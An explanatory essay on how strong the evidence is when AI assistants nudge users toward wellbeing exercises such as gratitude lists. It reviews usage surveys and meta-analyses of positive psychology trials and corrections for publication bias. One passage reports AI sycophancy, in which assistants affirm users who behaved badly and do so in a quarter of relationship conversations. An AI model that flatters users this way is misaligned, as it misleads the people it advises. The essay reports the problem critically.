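# Evidence standards for AI systems that nudge users toward better lives

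## What it means for an AI system to nudge someone toward a better life

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude give people a lot of advice about how to live, some of it unasked for. Suppose a user says they have had an awful week in which they argued with their manager, slept badly and had no energy left for friends. The assistant sympathizes, then suggests that each night before bed they write down three things that went well. It adds that research links gratitude to happiness.

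Psychologists call an exercise like this a positive psychology intervention, a practice or programme intended to raise wellbeing (how well a person's life goes for them) rather than treat an illness. Suggesting the exercise is a nudge. In behavioural economics, a nudge steers people by changing how a choice appears to them, without forbidding any option or altering the incentives much. For an AI system, the word can cover any unforced steering of a user toward a choice or habit. If a friend suggested the same list, nobody would ask for sources, but an assistant may suggest it to millions of people, in much the same words and with an air of scientific backing. That raises two questions: how good the evidence is that the steering helps, and how good it ought to be (the evidentiary bar) before a developer lets a system do it.

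### Four ways of steering

If a user asks, "What could I do in the evenings to feel less low?", an assistant that mentions the gratitude list is answering a request for advice. The answer still steers the user, because the assistant picks two or three ideas out of dozens. Developers can reduce this steering. For example, OpenAI wrote that when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help the person think it through, with questions and pros and cons, rather than give a verdict.

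In the exchange above, though, the user only complained, and the assistant volunteered the exercise. Someone who asks for help has already decided to change something, but an assistant that volunteers a suggestion is guessing that the person wants to change anything. Many people who describe a bad week just want to grumble about it.

Persuasion starts when the assistant tries to change the user's mind. If the user replies that gratitude lists sound silly, the assistant can drop the idea, or it can suggest a smaller first step, mention studies, and remind the user that they spoke last month of wanting to be less negative. The line between suggesting and persuading is blurry, but the more an assistant relies on the claim that "research shows this works", the more it matters whether research does show it.

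Steering by default requires no conversation about the subject. A developer sets it up once, and it reaches every user who does not switch it off. OpenAI, for example, has added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* described a 2025 feature that does research each night, using ChatGPT's memory of the user and their chat history, and provides updates the next day, such as next steps in training for a triathlon. A similar feature could just as easily send a message asking about the user's progress on a gratitude list.

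Wellbeing apps combine these behaviours on purpose. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one such app, Flourish, with American students. Its chatbot asks how the user feels, talks it over, recommends an activity such as the "three good things" exercise, and then rewards the user with badges and streaks. Most people who bring their troubles to an AI use a general-purpose assistant, which wasn't built as a wellbeing product and has no such programme.

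### How many people ask

The surveys' numbers differ widely, mostly because their questions differ. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that one in five adults under 30 used them this way.

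Surveys count more people when they ask about advice. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 27% of online US adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in May 2026. That category is broad, and 39% of the people in it had used AI to pass the time when bored or busy with something else. But 67% of the whole group (roughly 18% of all online adults) had sought advice on health, fitness or lifestyle, and 53% (roughly 14% of all online adults) agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people.

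British figures are similar. The Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, polled 2,000 adults and found that 21% use chatbots for personal guidance, as do 42% of Generation Z adults, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. Ipsos, a different pollster, had found nearly one in five in July 2025 (*Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*), so the two polls are weak evidence of any rise. The habit is more common among people who already use language models regularly. *Large Language Models in the UK*, by Enock and Margetts, found that 31% of them use the models for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions.

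Young people ask AI for advice the most. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% of whom had asked AI for advice of some kind. The research institute RAND asked American adolescents and young adults a narrower question, whether they turn to chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and found a much lower share. That share rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% in a November survey, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots*.

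Usage logs show smaller shares of personal advice than surveys do because they count conversations or messages instead of people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users, and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance. Of those, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages are about relationships and personal reflection. These low shares are compatible with the surveys, since someone who sends 49 messages about spreadsheets and one about their marriage has sought personal advice, but in only 2% of their messages.

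Even a small share of an audience this large is a lot of people. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than a billion users. If one in twenty asked for personal advice, that would be more than 50 million people. Anthropic's count also covers only conversations in which the user asks what to do, so it would leave out the user with the bad week, who got a gratitude list without asking for anything.

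### What has to be true for the nudge to help

For the gratitude list to improve that user's life, five things have to hold:

1. The exercise works. People who do it end up better off than they would have been otherwise.
2. The AI delivers it properly: it explains the exercise correctly and offers it to someone it suits.
3. The user does it.
4. The benefit lasts.
5. The exercise displaces nothing better.

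Psychologists have mostly studied whether the exercise works for people who agreed to take part and had instructions to follow. Whether it works when an AI delivers it is a separate question. AI models are known to be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users too readily. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* describes a 2026 Stanford study in which leading AI systems were 49% more likely than humans to affirm people who described behaving badly. Using an automated grader, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations with Claude, and in 25% of those about relationships. So an AI might suggest the gratitude list while also assuring the user that the manager was entirely to blame, and that assurance could affect the user's next week more than the list does.

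We partly know whether users follow through. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that about three quarters of people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later reported taking its advice. But reporting that you took some advice once shows much less follow-through than writing a list every night for a month. Partial uptake also reduces the average benefit proportionally. If half of the people who receive a suggested exercise do it, the average gain in wellbeing across everyone who received the suggestion is half the gain among those who did the exercise.

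Displacement is the hardest of the five to observe. Ten minutes with a notebook might replace ten minutes of scrolling, or a phone call to a sister. In Anthropic's data, 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. But a transcript cannot show whom the rest would have asked, or what anyone did after the chat ended.

Each kind of evidence therefore covers part of the chain. A trial in which researchers hand out paper diaries tests the exercise but not the chatbot. Transcripts show how the AI delivers its advice but little about what happens afterward. App logs show whether users come back. A trial that gives some people an assistant and others none tests most of the chain at once, up to its last questionnaire, but if it finds no benefit, it may not show which claim failed. Such a trial can also make the third claim look stronger than it is. Cachia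 and colleagues told participants to use Flourish at least twice a week, but someone who mentions a bad week to ChatGPT gets no such instruction.

### Measuring wellbeing

Nearly all of this research measures wellbeing by asking people about it. Mood questionnaires list feelings, and people rate how strongly they have had each one, today or over the past week or so. The Flourish trial's questionnaire averages ratings of calm, well-being and vigour into a score for positive mood, and ratings of depression, anxiety and anger into a score for negative mood. For life satisfaction, people rate their life as a whole from 0 to 10, or say how far they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". For meaning, they report whether their life has purpose and direction. Some scales of "flourishing" combine meaning with relationships, engagement and self-acceptance.

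Measures of wellbeing don't always change together. The parent of a newborn may be exhausted and irritable yet find life more meaningful than ever. By the end of the Flourish trial, students with the app reported more positive mood than the comparison group, but there was no significant effect on negative mood. A claim that something "improves wellbeing" is incomplete unless it specifies which measure changed.

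Self-report has several weaknesses. People remember last week imperfectly, and their current mood colours their view of everything else. They also use scales differently, so one person's 7 is another's 5, though in a large trial random allocation should spread these differences about evenly across the groups. Random allocation does not remove demand characteristics, the cues from which participants work out what the researchers hope to find. Someone who has spent three weeks writing gratitude lists knows what the final questionnaire is for. Gratitude exercises also train people to call good things to mind, so participants may give more positive answers without feeling much different from hour to hour.

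Researchers keep using self-report because there is no obvious replacement. Sick days, sleep and friends' opinions are useful checks, but each measures only something related to wellbeing, and how people's lives seem to them is a large part of what anyone wants to know.

### How trials isolate the effect

People who complain of a bad week usually feel better the week after, whatever they do. Researchers who only compared how people felt before and after writing a gratitude list would wrongly credit the list with that recovery. A randomised trial avoids this mistake by assigning people by chance to the exercise or to a comparison group. The recovery that would have happened anyway is about the same in both groups, so a difference between them beyond what chance would produce comes from what the researchers gave only one group.

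A trial's result depends heavily on what the comparison group does. With a waitlist control, that group waits to receive the gratitude exercise, so the trial compares the exercise with nothing and the result includes the effects of attention, hope and wanting to please. An active control gives the group something of similar effort and appeal, such as writing down the day's events, which makes it easier to credit a difference to the gratitude itself. The Flourish trial used a waitlist, and Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that general engagement or demand characteristics could explain some of its effects.

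Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before seeing the data. Without it, researchers can measure many outcomes and report whichever came out well, perhaps without noticing. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A team that tests twenty unrelated outcomes of a useless exercise has a 64% chance of at least one significant result.

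### Reading an effect size

Studies use different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The usual one is d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' scores spread around the average. If life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale has a standard deviation of 2 points, a gain of 0.4 points is d = 0.20. Hedges' g is d with a small correction for small samples. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so d = 0.20 corresponds to r = 0.10.

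When scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, d can be read in two more intuitive ways. At d = 0.20, the average treated person scores at about the 58th percentile of the comparison group, and a randomly chosen treated person outscores a randomly chosen untreated one about 56% of the time. Both numbers would be 50 if the treatment had no effect. The formulas are Φ(d) and Φ(d/√2), respectively, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

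| d | r | Average treated person's percentile in the comparison group | Chance that a treated person outscores an untreated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 54th | 53% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 58th | 56% |
| 0.33 | 0.16 | 63rd | 59% |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 69th | 64% |
| 0.80 | 0.37 | 79th | 71% |

In the Flourish trial, the difference in positive mood at six weeks was d = 0.33. This is an average, so everyone might have gained slightly, or a minority might have gained a lot while the rest gained nothing.

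Small effects are hard to detect, which can distort the published record. A trial needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.20. With 40 in each group, chance variation is so large that the result reaches significance only if the observed d is about 0.45 or more, over twice the true value. About one in seven of these smaller trials will reach that threshold by chance. If journals prefer positive findings, or researchers don't publish disappointing ones, those are the trials that readers see. This publication bias tends to produce a small-study effect, in which smaller trials report larger benefits. Smaller trials may also report larger benefits because they deliver the exercise with more care or recruit people with more room to improve. But a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies statistically, will overstate the benefit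 if it averages a biased set of trials without correcting for the missing ones.

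## What pooled trials of positive psychology exercises report

A remark like "research links gratitude to happiness" is based on hundreds of trials. Several teams have pooled these trials since 2009, and the average effects they report range from about 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations. An assistant could therefore find a meta-analysis to support either a modest claim or a bold one.

### The exercises

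Several of the best-known exercises took their current form in an online trial that Seligman, Steen and colleagues described in *Positive Psychology Progress* in 2005. The main ones in the wider literature are:

- Three good things: the nightly list of things that went well, with a reason why each one happened.
- Gratitude letters: people write to someone who was especially kind to them and whom they never properly thanked. In the 2005 trial they delivered the letter in person. Other researchers tell people to keep it to themselves, and Layous and Lyubomirsky (2014) report benefits for the writer either way.
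- Using strengths: people fill in a questionnaire that ranks character strengths such as curiosity, fairness and humour, then use one of their top five in a new way every day.
- Best possible self: people write about a future in which everything has gone as well as it could.
- Acts of kindness: people do a set number of kind things for others, or just keep count of the kind things they already do.
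- Mindfulness: people practise paying attention to the present moment without judging it, usually by meditating. It comes from an older tradition, and some reviewers leave it out.

Seligman and colleagues recruited 577 adults through a website and gave each of them either one exercise or a placebo task, writing about early memories every night, for a week. At the end of the week every group was happier, including the placebo group, which was back at its starting level a week later. The gratitude visit produced the largest rise in happiness, but that gain was gone by three months. People who had listed three good things or used their strengths in new ways were still happier six months later than at the start.

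The lasting gains were greatest among people who kept doing the exercise after the week ended, without being asked. Continued practice may have made them happier, or people the exercise suited may have been more likely to continue. The analysis also covered only the 411 people who completed every questionnaire, all of whom had clicked on a link labelled "Happiness Exercises" and so were already keen to try one.

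### How a meta-analysis pools trials

A meta-analyst first converts each trial's result to an effect size. If a trial measured happiness in three ways, the analyst usually averages the three. The analyst then averages across trials, and the result depends on how much weight each trial gets. *Enhancing Well-Being and Alleviating Depressive Symptoms With Positive Psychology Interventions* (Sin and Lyubomirsky, 2009) lists a trial of forgiveness therapy with 12 people and an effect of r = 0.84, and the Seligman trial, with 411 people and r = 0.06. The simple average of these two effects is 0.45, but the average weighted by number of participants is 0.08.

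Most analysts weight each trial by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error (the typical size of its chance error). A trial with 400 people per group then counts about ten times as much as one with 40. This is the fixed-effect model, which assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. This is hard to believe when one trial tests a week of list-writing and another tests three months of therapy.

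A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary from trial to trial. It adds the variance of the true effects, τ², to each trial's squared standard error, SE², so each trial's weight becomes 1/(SE² + τ²). Since τ² is the same for every trial, the weights become more equal as τ² grows, and small trials gain influence.

A pooled result can depend on the statistical model used. *The Effectiveness of Positive Psychology Interventions for Promoting Well-being of Adults* (Lim and Tierney, 2022) compared positive psychology with other psychological treatments for adults with depression. Under a random-effects model, positive psychology had an advantage in happiness of g = 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.53, which is compatible with no advantage. Under a fixed-effect model the advantage was statistically significant, because one online trial with 741 participants outweighed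 the other, much smaller ones. Lim and Tierney called the evidence inconclusive.

Analysts also report heterogeneity, usually as I², the percentage of the variation in results that comes from real differences between trials rather than chance. By convention, 25% is low, 50% moderate and 75% high. When I² is high, the average may be a poor guide to the effect of any particular exercise.

### The published averages

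Sin and Lyubomirsky pooled 49 studies of how positive psychology interventions (PPIs) affect wellbeing, with 4,235 participants, and found an average effect of r = .29, or about d = 0.61. They concluded that "not only do PPIs work, they work well". They illustrated the effect by imagining 100 people who receive an intervention and 100 who do not, and said that 65 of the first group would gain in wellbeing, against 35 of the second. The 65 and 35 are better understood as the number in each group who end up above the midpoint of the combined group, which can happen without any improvement. If scores follow a bell curve, the figures are closer to 62 and 38.

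Even in 2009, the average of .29 was a poor guide to what a gratitude list would do. It is unweighted, so the trial with 12 people counts as much as the one with 411. It also combines brief exercises with individual therapy, life coaching and mindfulness courses. Among the 28 studies in which people did the exercise on their own, the average was .20. Eight of the studies in Sin and Lyubomirsky's table tested gratitude alone, and their effects average about r = .08 (d = 0.16) and range from −.31 to .32. In two trials of acts of kindness, with 84 and 285 people, the effects were zero and −.04.

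Sin and Lyubomirsky found signs that their analysis was missing unpublished studies with null results. They calculated that it would take 2,519 such studies to make their overall result non-significant. That calculation tests whether the average effect is zero, but a real effect can still be much smaller than the published average.

Bolier, Haverman and colleagues (2013), in *Positive psychology interventions*, used stricter criteria, including only randomised trials and leaving out mindfulness, forgiveness therapy and life review. Across 39 studies with 6,139 participants, they found d = 0.34 for subjective wellbeing (mood and life satisfaction) and d = 0.20 for psychological wellbeing (such as purpose and mastery). Removing one or two extreme results lowered these to 0.26 and 0.17. Three to six months later the effects were 0.22 and 0.16, although few trials followed people for that long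 and many participants had dropped out. Bolier and colleagues rated 20 of the studies as low quality, 18 as medium and one as high.

*Effectiveness of positive psychology interventions* (Carr et al., 2021) pooled 347 studies with over 72,000 participants in 41 countries, including children and people with clinical problems, and found an effect of g = 0.39 on wellbeing. The average programme had ten sessions over six weeks, much more than a suggestion in a chat window. Lim and Tierney report that Carr's team rated 164 of the studies as low quality and 152 as fair.

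Reviewers have since pooled 198 meta-analyses, covering 4,065 studies and about half a million participants. They too found small to medium benefits, which had partly lasted at follow-ups averaging seven and a half months. Their definition of positive psychology was broad enough to include yoga and physical exercise. Pooling meta-analyses does not correct flaws in the original trials, however many participants are included. Different meta-analyses also tend to include the same trials. For example, 19 of Bolier's 39 studies had already appeared in Sin and Lyubomirsky's review.

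For gratitude, the best match to the user with the bad week is *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gratitude interventions on well-being across cultures* (Choi, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered analysis of 145 papers with 24,804 participants in 28 countries. The average effect was g = 0.19, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.22. Effects differed between countries for reasons that Choi and colleagues could not identify. *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being* (2026) has since tested six brief practices in 34 countries. Lyubomirsky's own group has also become more cautious, with Vannoy, Walsh and colleagues (2026) describing the average effects of gratitude exercises as small to moderate and highly variable.

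### A network of 183 trials

The most favourable recent estimates for the general public come from Wilkie, Fisher and colleagues, in *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted in October 2025. They pooled 183 randomised trials with 22,811 adults who had no diagnosed condition. A network meta-analysis compares many interventions at once, including pairs that few or no trials have compared directly. If the effect compared with no treatment is 0.44 for mindfulness and 0.49 for yoga, the estimated advantage of yoga over mindfulness is about 0.05.

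Most of the effects were between 0.4 and 0.5. Single positive psychology exercises, such as three good things and best possible self, had an effect of 0.41, mindfulness 0.44 and physical exercise 0.42. Programmes that combined several positive psychology exercises had a slightly smaller effect, 0.31. The largest effect, 0.73, was for physical activity combined with a psychological exercise, but only one trial had compared such a combination with a control group, and its sessions lasted ten minutes. Nearly all of these estimates are for how people felt right after the programme ended, because too few trials followed people for longer.

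Results varied a great deal between trials. Wilkie and colleagues report an I² of 74% and a τ of 0.34. If the true effects of single exercises follow a bell curve centered on 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.34, about one in nine is below zero. A τ that large also makes the trials' weights more equal, so small trials strongly influence the average. A trial with 400 people per group counts only about 1.4 times as much as one with 40.

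Wilkie and colleagues judged 110 of the 183 trials to be at high risk of bias, 61 to raise some concerns and 12 to be at low risk. Many reports did not mention an analysis plan fixed in advance. Only a third of the trials included everyone assigned in the analysis, and leaving out people who quit can make an exercise look better than it is if they quit because they disliked it. When Wilkie and colleagues excluded the 110 high-risk trials, most conclusions held, but the effect of multi-exercise programmes fell to 0.26 and was no longer significant.

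Egger's test, which checks whether less precise trials report larger benefits, also showed a clear small-study effect (P < 0.001). Wilkie and colleagues then reran the analysis without small trials, got nearly the same results, and concluded that publication bias was unlikely to have influenced their findings much.

The analysis removed only trials with fewer than 45 people in total, which were the smallest quarter. This rules out the possibility that the smallest trials were raising the average effect, but the effects in the remaining trials may still be inflated, since most of those trials were also far too small to detect a modest effect reliably.

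The average trial in the review had about 125 people. With two equal groups, a trial of that size reaches significance only if the observed effect is about 0.35 or more. If the true effect were 0.20 and journals published only significant results, published trials of this size would average about 0.45, and removing every trial with fewer than 45 people would not change that average. Journals do publish null results, so the real distortion is probably smaller, but an average of 0.4 to 0.5 could hold up after small trials are removed and still be well above the true effect.

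Wilkie and colleagues also added seven unpublished trials, which changed the estimates by at most 0.03. That is mildly reassuring, but seven trials are few compared with 183, and a search can find only unpublished trials that left some public trace.

### Why the averages differ

Wilkie and colleagues note that earlier estimates ranged from r = 0.10, in a 2019 reanalysis by White, Uttl and Holder, to Carr's g = 0.39. Some of this spread comes from statistical corrections, but the reviews also pooled different things.

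The effect of inclusion rules is clearest in the gap between Sin and Lyubomirsky's average of 0.61 and Bolier's 0.34, which Bolier and colleagues attribute partly to excluding non-randomised studies and neighbouring therapies. Wider rules can raise the average again. In Carr's review, the people who benefited most were in non-Western countries, had clinical problems and attended longer programmes. Lim and Tierney describe another review of 28 trials, mostly from the Middle East and Asia, that found moderate to large effects. Its reviewers rated 23 of the trials as low quality and warned that the effects were probably overestimates.

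Effects also vary by outcome. Choi and colleagues found larger effects on positive mood than on other measures. *Efficacy of seven gratitude interventions for promoting subjective well-being* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a single experiment. Compared with four control conditions, the exercises improved emotions fairly reliably but raised life satisfaction less consistently. This would be expected if thinking about good things lifts mood for a while without changing a person's job, health or marriage.

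The reviews conflict on length and format. Sin and Lyubomirsky found an average of r = .50 for individual therapy and .20 for exercises that people did alone. Wilkie and colleagues found that programmes of five to eight weeks did better than those of two to four weeks, but found no detectable difference between taking part in person, online or alone. These are all comparisons between trials, and nobody assigned length or format at random. A twelve-week therapy programme and a one-week diary also differ in who signs up and how much they hope to gain. A gratitude list from a chatbot resembles the short, solitary exercises, so if length and personal contact matter, the larger averages are too high an estimate of its effect.

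### What the comparison group was doing

An exercise looks considerably more effective when the comparison group gets nothing. The table gives effects on wellbeing or happiness, with Sin and Lyubomirsky's correlations converted to d.

| Review | Against no treatment | Against a neutral or placebo task | Against another exercise or treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sin and Lyubomirsky | 0.80 | 0.28 (neutral), 0.37 (placebo) | 0.61 (usual treatment) |
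| Carr and colleagues | 0.55 | – | 0.31 |
| Kirca and colleagues, gratitude letters and similar | – | 0.22 | 0.12, not significant |
| Lim and Tierney, adults with depression | – | – | 0.20, not significant |

The 0.61 against usual treatment is the exception, and it comes from seven studies averaging 46 people each. Sin and Lyubomirsky also found that the differences between control groups were significant under only one of their two statistical models, but Carr's much larger review found differences in the same direction.

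Kirca, Malouff and Meynadier (2023), in *The Effect of Expressed Gratitude Interventions on Psychological Wellbeing*, separated the two kinds of active control most carefully. They pooled 25 trials in which people expressed gratitude to someone, usually in a letter. The effect was g = 0.22 against neutral tasks, such as writing about the week's activities. It was 0.12 against exercises that might themselves raise wellbeing, such as acts of kindness or best possible self, and fell to 0.06 when they removed one outlier. Two exercises that work equally well would also show no difference, so gratitude letters may still be useful. But an assistant has little reason to recommend one over another exercise that the user would enjoy more.

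A control task can also make an exercise look more effective than it is. Some early gratitude trials asked the comparison group to list the day's hassles, which may well have lowered their mood. According to *A Mobile App–Based Gratitude Intervention's Effect on Mental Well-Being in University Students*, the first review of gratitude trials found that gratitude exercises had a benefit over listing hassles but not over other control conditions.

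Wilkie and colleagues tested whether the type of control group mattered by comparing waitlists with no intervention. They found no difference, but people in both groups do nothing. In their network, 15 of the trial groups received educational material, such as information about mental health or healthy habits, which is a rough substitute for an active control. Single positive psychology exercises beat education by only 0.15 (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.42), and nearly all of that estimate is indirect.

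The right comparison depends on the claim. Many users who ignore an assistant's suggestion would do nothing instead, so a trial against no treatment is closer to their situation. If part of the benefit in such a trial comes from hope, users can get that benefit too. Demand characteristics don't help users, though, and self-report cannot separate their effect from that of hope. If the assistant claims that gratitude itself makes people happier, the relevant comparison is with a neutral task, which supports an effect of about 0.2 for gratitude letters.

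For someone with depression, the alternative to these exercises might be therapy. Lim and Tierney pooled ten trials that compared positive psychology with other treatments. In half of them, the other treatment was cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard treatment for depression that works on patterns of thought and behaviour. They expected positive psychology to raise happiness more, since building wellbeing is its stated purpose, but found no significant advantage in happiness or in relief from depression. The results don't establish that the treatments are equally good, because the confidence intervals include a moderate advantage for positive psychology and a small one for the other treatments. Most of the positive psychology programmes also combined several exercises, often over weeks of group sessions, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a gratitude list alone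 could replace treatment.

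## What remains after correcting for small and unpublished studies

Statisticians have several methods for estimating how much a meta-analysis overstates an effect because disappointing trials went unpublished. *Meta-analyses of positive psychology interventions* (White, Uttl and Holder, 2019) applied one of these methods to the two best-known reviews, and the average benefit for wellbeing fell to about r = .10, or d = 0.20.

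### How a selective literature inflates an effect

Suppose gratitude lists raise wellbeing, but only by d = 0.10. A trial with 20 people per group has a standard error of about 0.32, so its result is significant only if the observed d is above about 0.62. With 500 people per group, the standard error is about 0.06 and the threshold is about 0.12. If journals publish only significant positive results, every published trial with 20 people per group must exaggerate the effect at least sixfold.

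The table shows what would happen to trials of four sizes under that rule.

| People per group | Smallest significant d | Share of trials that reach it | Average d among those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | 5% | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 7% | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 11% | 0.34 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 35% | 0.17 |

If researchers ran 100 trials of each size, journals would publish about 58 of the 400. The simple average of those 58 would be 0.29, nearly three times the true effect. Weighting them by precision would lower the average to 0.19, because the published estimates from large trials are less inflated, but that is still almost double the true effect.

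Real journals are less strict than this, but small trials are common in psychology. *What Meta-Analyses Reveal about the Replicability of Psychological Research* (Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos, 2017) surveyed 200 meta-analyses covering nearly 8,000 papers and estimated that a typical study had a 36% chance of detecting the effect it tested for. The paper also points out that researchers with small samples may have to try more outcomes or analyses before a result is large enough to be significant.

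### Funnel plots and Egger's test

The usual way to look for missing trials is a funnel plot, which shows each trial as a dot. The horizontal axis shows the trial's effect and the vertical axis shows its standard error, with the most precise trials at the top. If no trials are missing, the dots scatter evenly around the true effect and spread out toward the bottom, like an upside-down funnel. If small trials with disappointing results are missing, the bottom left corner is empty.

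Linden, Pollet and Hönekopp (2024), in *Publication bias in psychology*, simulated 100 studies with a true effect of d = 0.2. Sample size and effect size were unrelated across the full set, but their correlation was −.59 among the statistically significant studies.

Egger's regression test checks for the same lopsidedness numerically. The analyst fits a line,

d = b₀ + b₁ × SE,

where SE is a trial's standard error and each trial's weight is 1/SE². If the slope b₁ is clearly above zero, less precise trials report larger effects. The test cannot show why they do. It can also miss real bias, especially when there are few trials. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) warns that funnel plots and Egger's test often lack the power to settle the matter, so a non-significant result is only weak reassurance.

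### Fail-safe N and trim and fill

Sin and Lyubomirsky's figure of 2,519 unpublished null studies, the number needed to make their result non-significant, is known as a fail-safe N. In its usual form,

N = (Σz)² / 2.71 − k,

where k is the number of published trials and z is each trial's effect divided by its standard error.

White and colleagues explain that meta-analysts no longer rely on the fail-safe N, partly because it tests only whether the effect is zero and partly because it assumes that the missing trials average zero. If journals select the best results for publication, the unpublished trials average less than the true effect.

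Even a small error in that assumption can be serious. Suppose an exercise is useless, researchers run 4,000 equally large trials of it, and journals publish only the 100 that come out significantly positive by chance. The fail-safe N would be about 20,000, five times the 3,900 trials actually missing, so the finding would look very secure. Yet adding those missing trials would bring the average effect down to zero.

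Bolier and colleagues used a later version of the fail-safe N, along with trim and fill, a method that Duval and Tweedie developed for estimating how many trials are missing and correcting the average. *Testing for Publication Bias in Diagnostic Meta-Analysis* (2022) sets out the logic. One version works as follows:

1. Calculate the pooled average and rank the trials by their distance from it, in either direction.
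2. Starting with the most distant trial, count how many in a row lie on the favourable side. That count minus one is the estimated number of missing trials.
3. Remove that many of the most favourable trials, recalculate the average, and repeat until the number settles.
4. Put the removed trials back, add an imaginary mirror image of each one on the unfavourable side, and take the average of the whole set.

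The method works best when all trials share one true effect. In simulations with 50 trials, *Simulation Models for Aggregated Data Meta-Analysis* (2020) found that the corrected estimate had little or no bias under that condition, but that the bias grew as the true effects varied more. Trials of positive psychology exercises vary a great deal.

### Estimating what a very large trial would find

Other methods rely on the large trials because their results can be exaggerated the least. The simplest is the top-10% rule, which averages the most precise tenth of the trials and ignores the rest. In the invented literature of 58 published trials, this gives 0.17. But the rule discards a lot of information, and with 20 trials it leaves only two.

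PET-PEESE uses all the trials. PET fits Egger's line again, but the analyst now reads off b₀, the effect the line predicts for a trial with a standard error of zero, which would need infinitely many participants. PEESE replaces SE with SE², which gives a curve that is nearly flat among large trials and steeper among small ones. This shape makes sense if the effect is real, because large trials then usually reach significance without an exaggerated estimate.

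*Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations* (2025) gives the rule for choosing between PET and PEESE, which is to use PEESE if the PET estimate is significantly above zero (in a one-tailed test at the 10% level) and PET otherwise. The paper also credits PET-PEESE with correctly indicating that ego depletion, the theory that using willpower leaves people with less of it, would fail to replicate.

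Both methods can still be wrong. When fitted to the averages in the invented literature, PET gives 0.02 and PEESE gives 0.14, but the true effect is 0.10. Those averages contain no random noise, so the errors come entirely from the shape of the curve.

Limit meta-analysis, the method White and colleagues chose, is a close relative. It adds the variance of the true effects, τ², to the regression:

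d = β + α × √(SE² + τ²).

The corrected estimate is again the prediction for an infinitely large trial, β + ατ. If the true effects are all the same, τ is zero and the line is identical to PET's, so the method can over-correct as PET does. As τ grows, the line flattens near the top of the funnel, which usually makes the correction milder.

### Reanalysing the two classic reviews

White and colleagues analyzed each review twice. They first pooled the effect sizes printed in the review, using a random-effects model, and then recalculated the effect sizes from the original papers and pooled those. Both times they applied limit meta-analysis. The table gives their results as correlations, which are about half the equivalent d. For depression, a positive correlation means that symptoms improved.

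| Review and outcome | Published average | Re-pooled | Re-pooled and corrected (95% interval) | Re-extracted | Re-extracted and corrected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sin and Lyubomirsky, wellbeing | .29 | .24 | .08 (.00 to .15) | .23 | .10 (−.01 to .20) |
| Bolier, subjective wellbeing | .17 | .17 | .13 (.02 to .24) | .19 | .13 (.00 to .26) |
| Bolier, psychological wellbeing | .10 | .09 | .02 (−.04 to .08) | .15 | .02 (−.09 to .13) |
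| Sin and Lyubomirsky, depression | .31 | .25 | .04 (−.05 to .13) | .26 | −.03 (−.17 to .11) |
| Bolier, depression | .11 | .10 | .02 (−.04 to .07) | .14 | .10 (.01 to .19) |

Weighting Sin and Lyubomirsky's studies by precision accounts for about a quarter of the fall from .29 to .08. The correction for small-study effects accounts for the rest, and Egger's test gave strong evidence of such effects (p < .001).

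White and colleagues summarise the effect on wellbeing as small but significant, at about r = .10, which is fair for mood and life satisfaction. In Bolier's data on these outcomes, the funnel plot was not clearly lopsided, and the correction lowered the average only from r = .17 to .13 (d = 0.26). For psychological wellbeing, which includes purpose and mastery, the corrected estimate was .02 both times. An assistant that suggests a gratitude list to lift someone's mood therefore has better support than one that promises a more meaningful life.

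The evidence for relieving depression is weaker still. Sin and Lyubomirsky's and Bolier's data yield five estimates that correct for small-study effects, counting Bolier's re-pooled data once with outliers and once without. Four of the five are close to zero. The fifth, from Bolier's re-extracted data, rests on 14 studies, and removing one study with 20 people raised it from .10 to .15. White and colleagues describe the results for depression as variable and sensitive to outliers.

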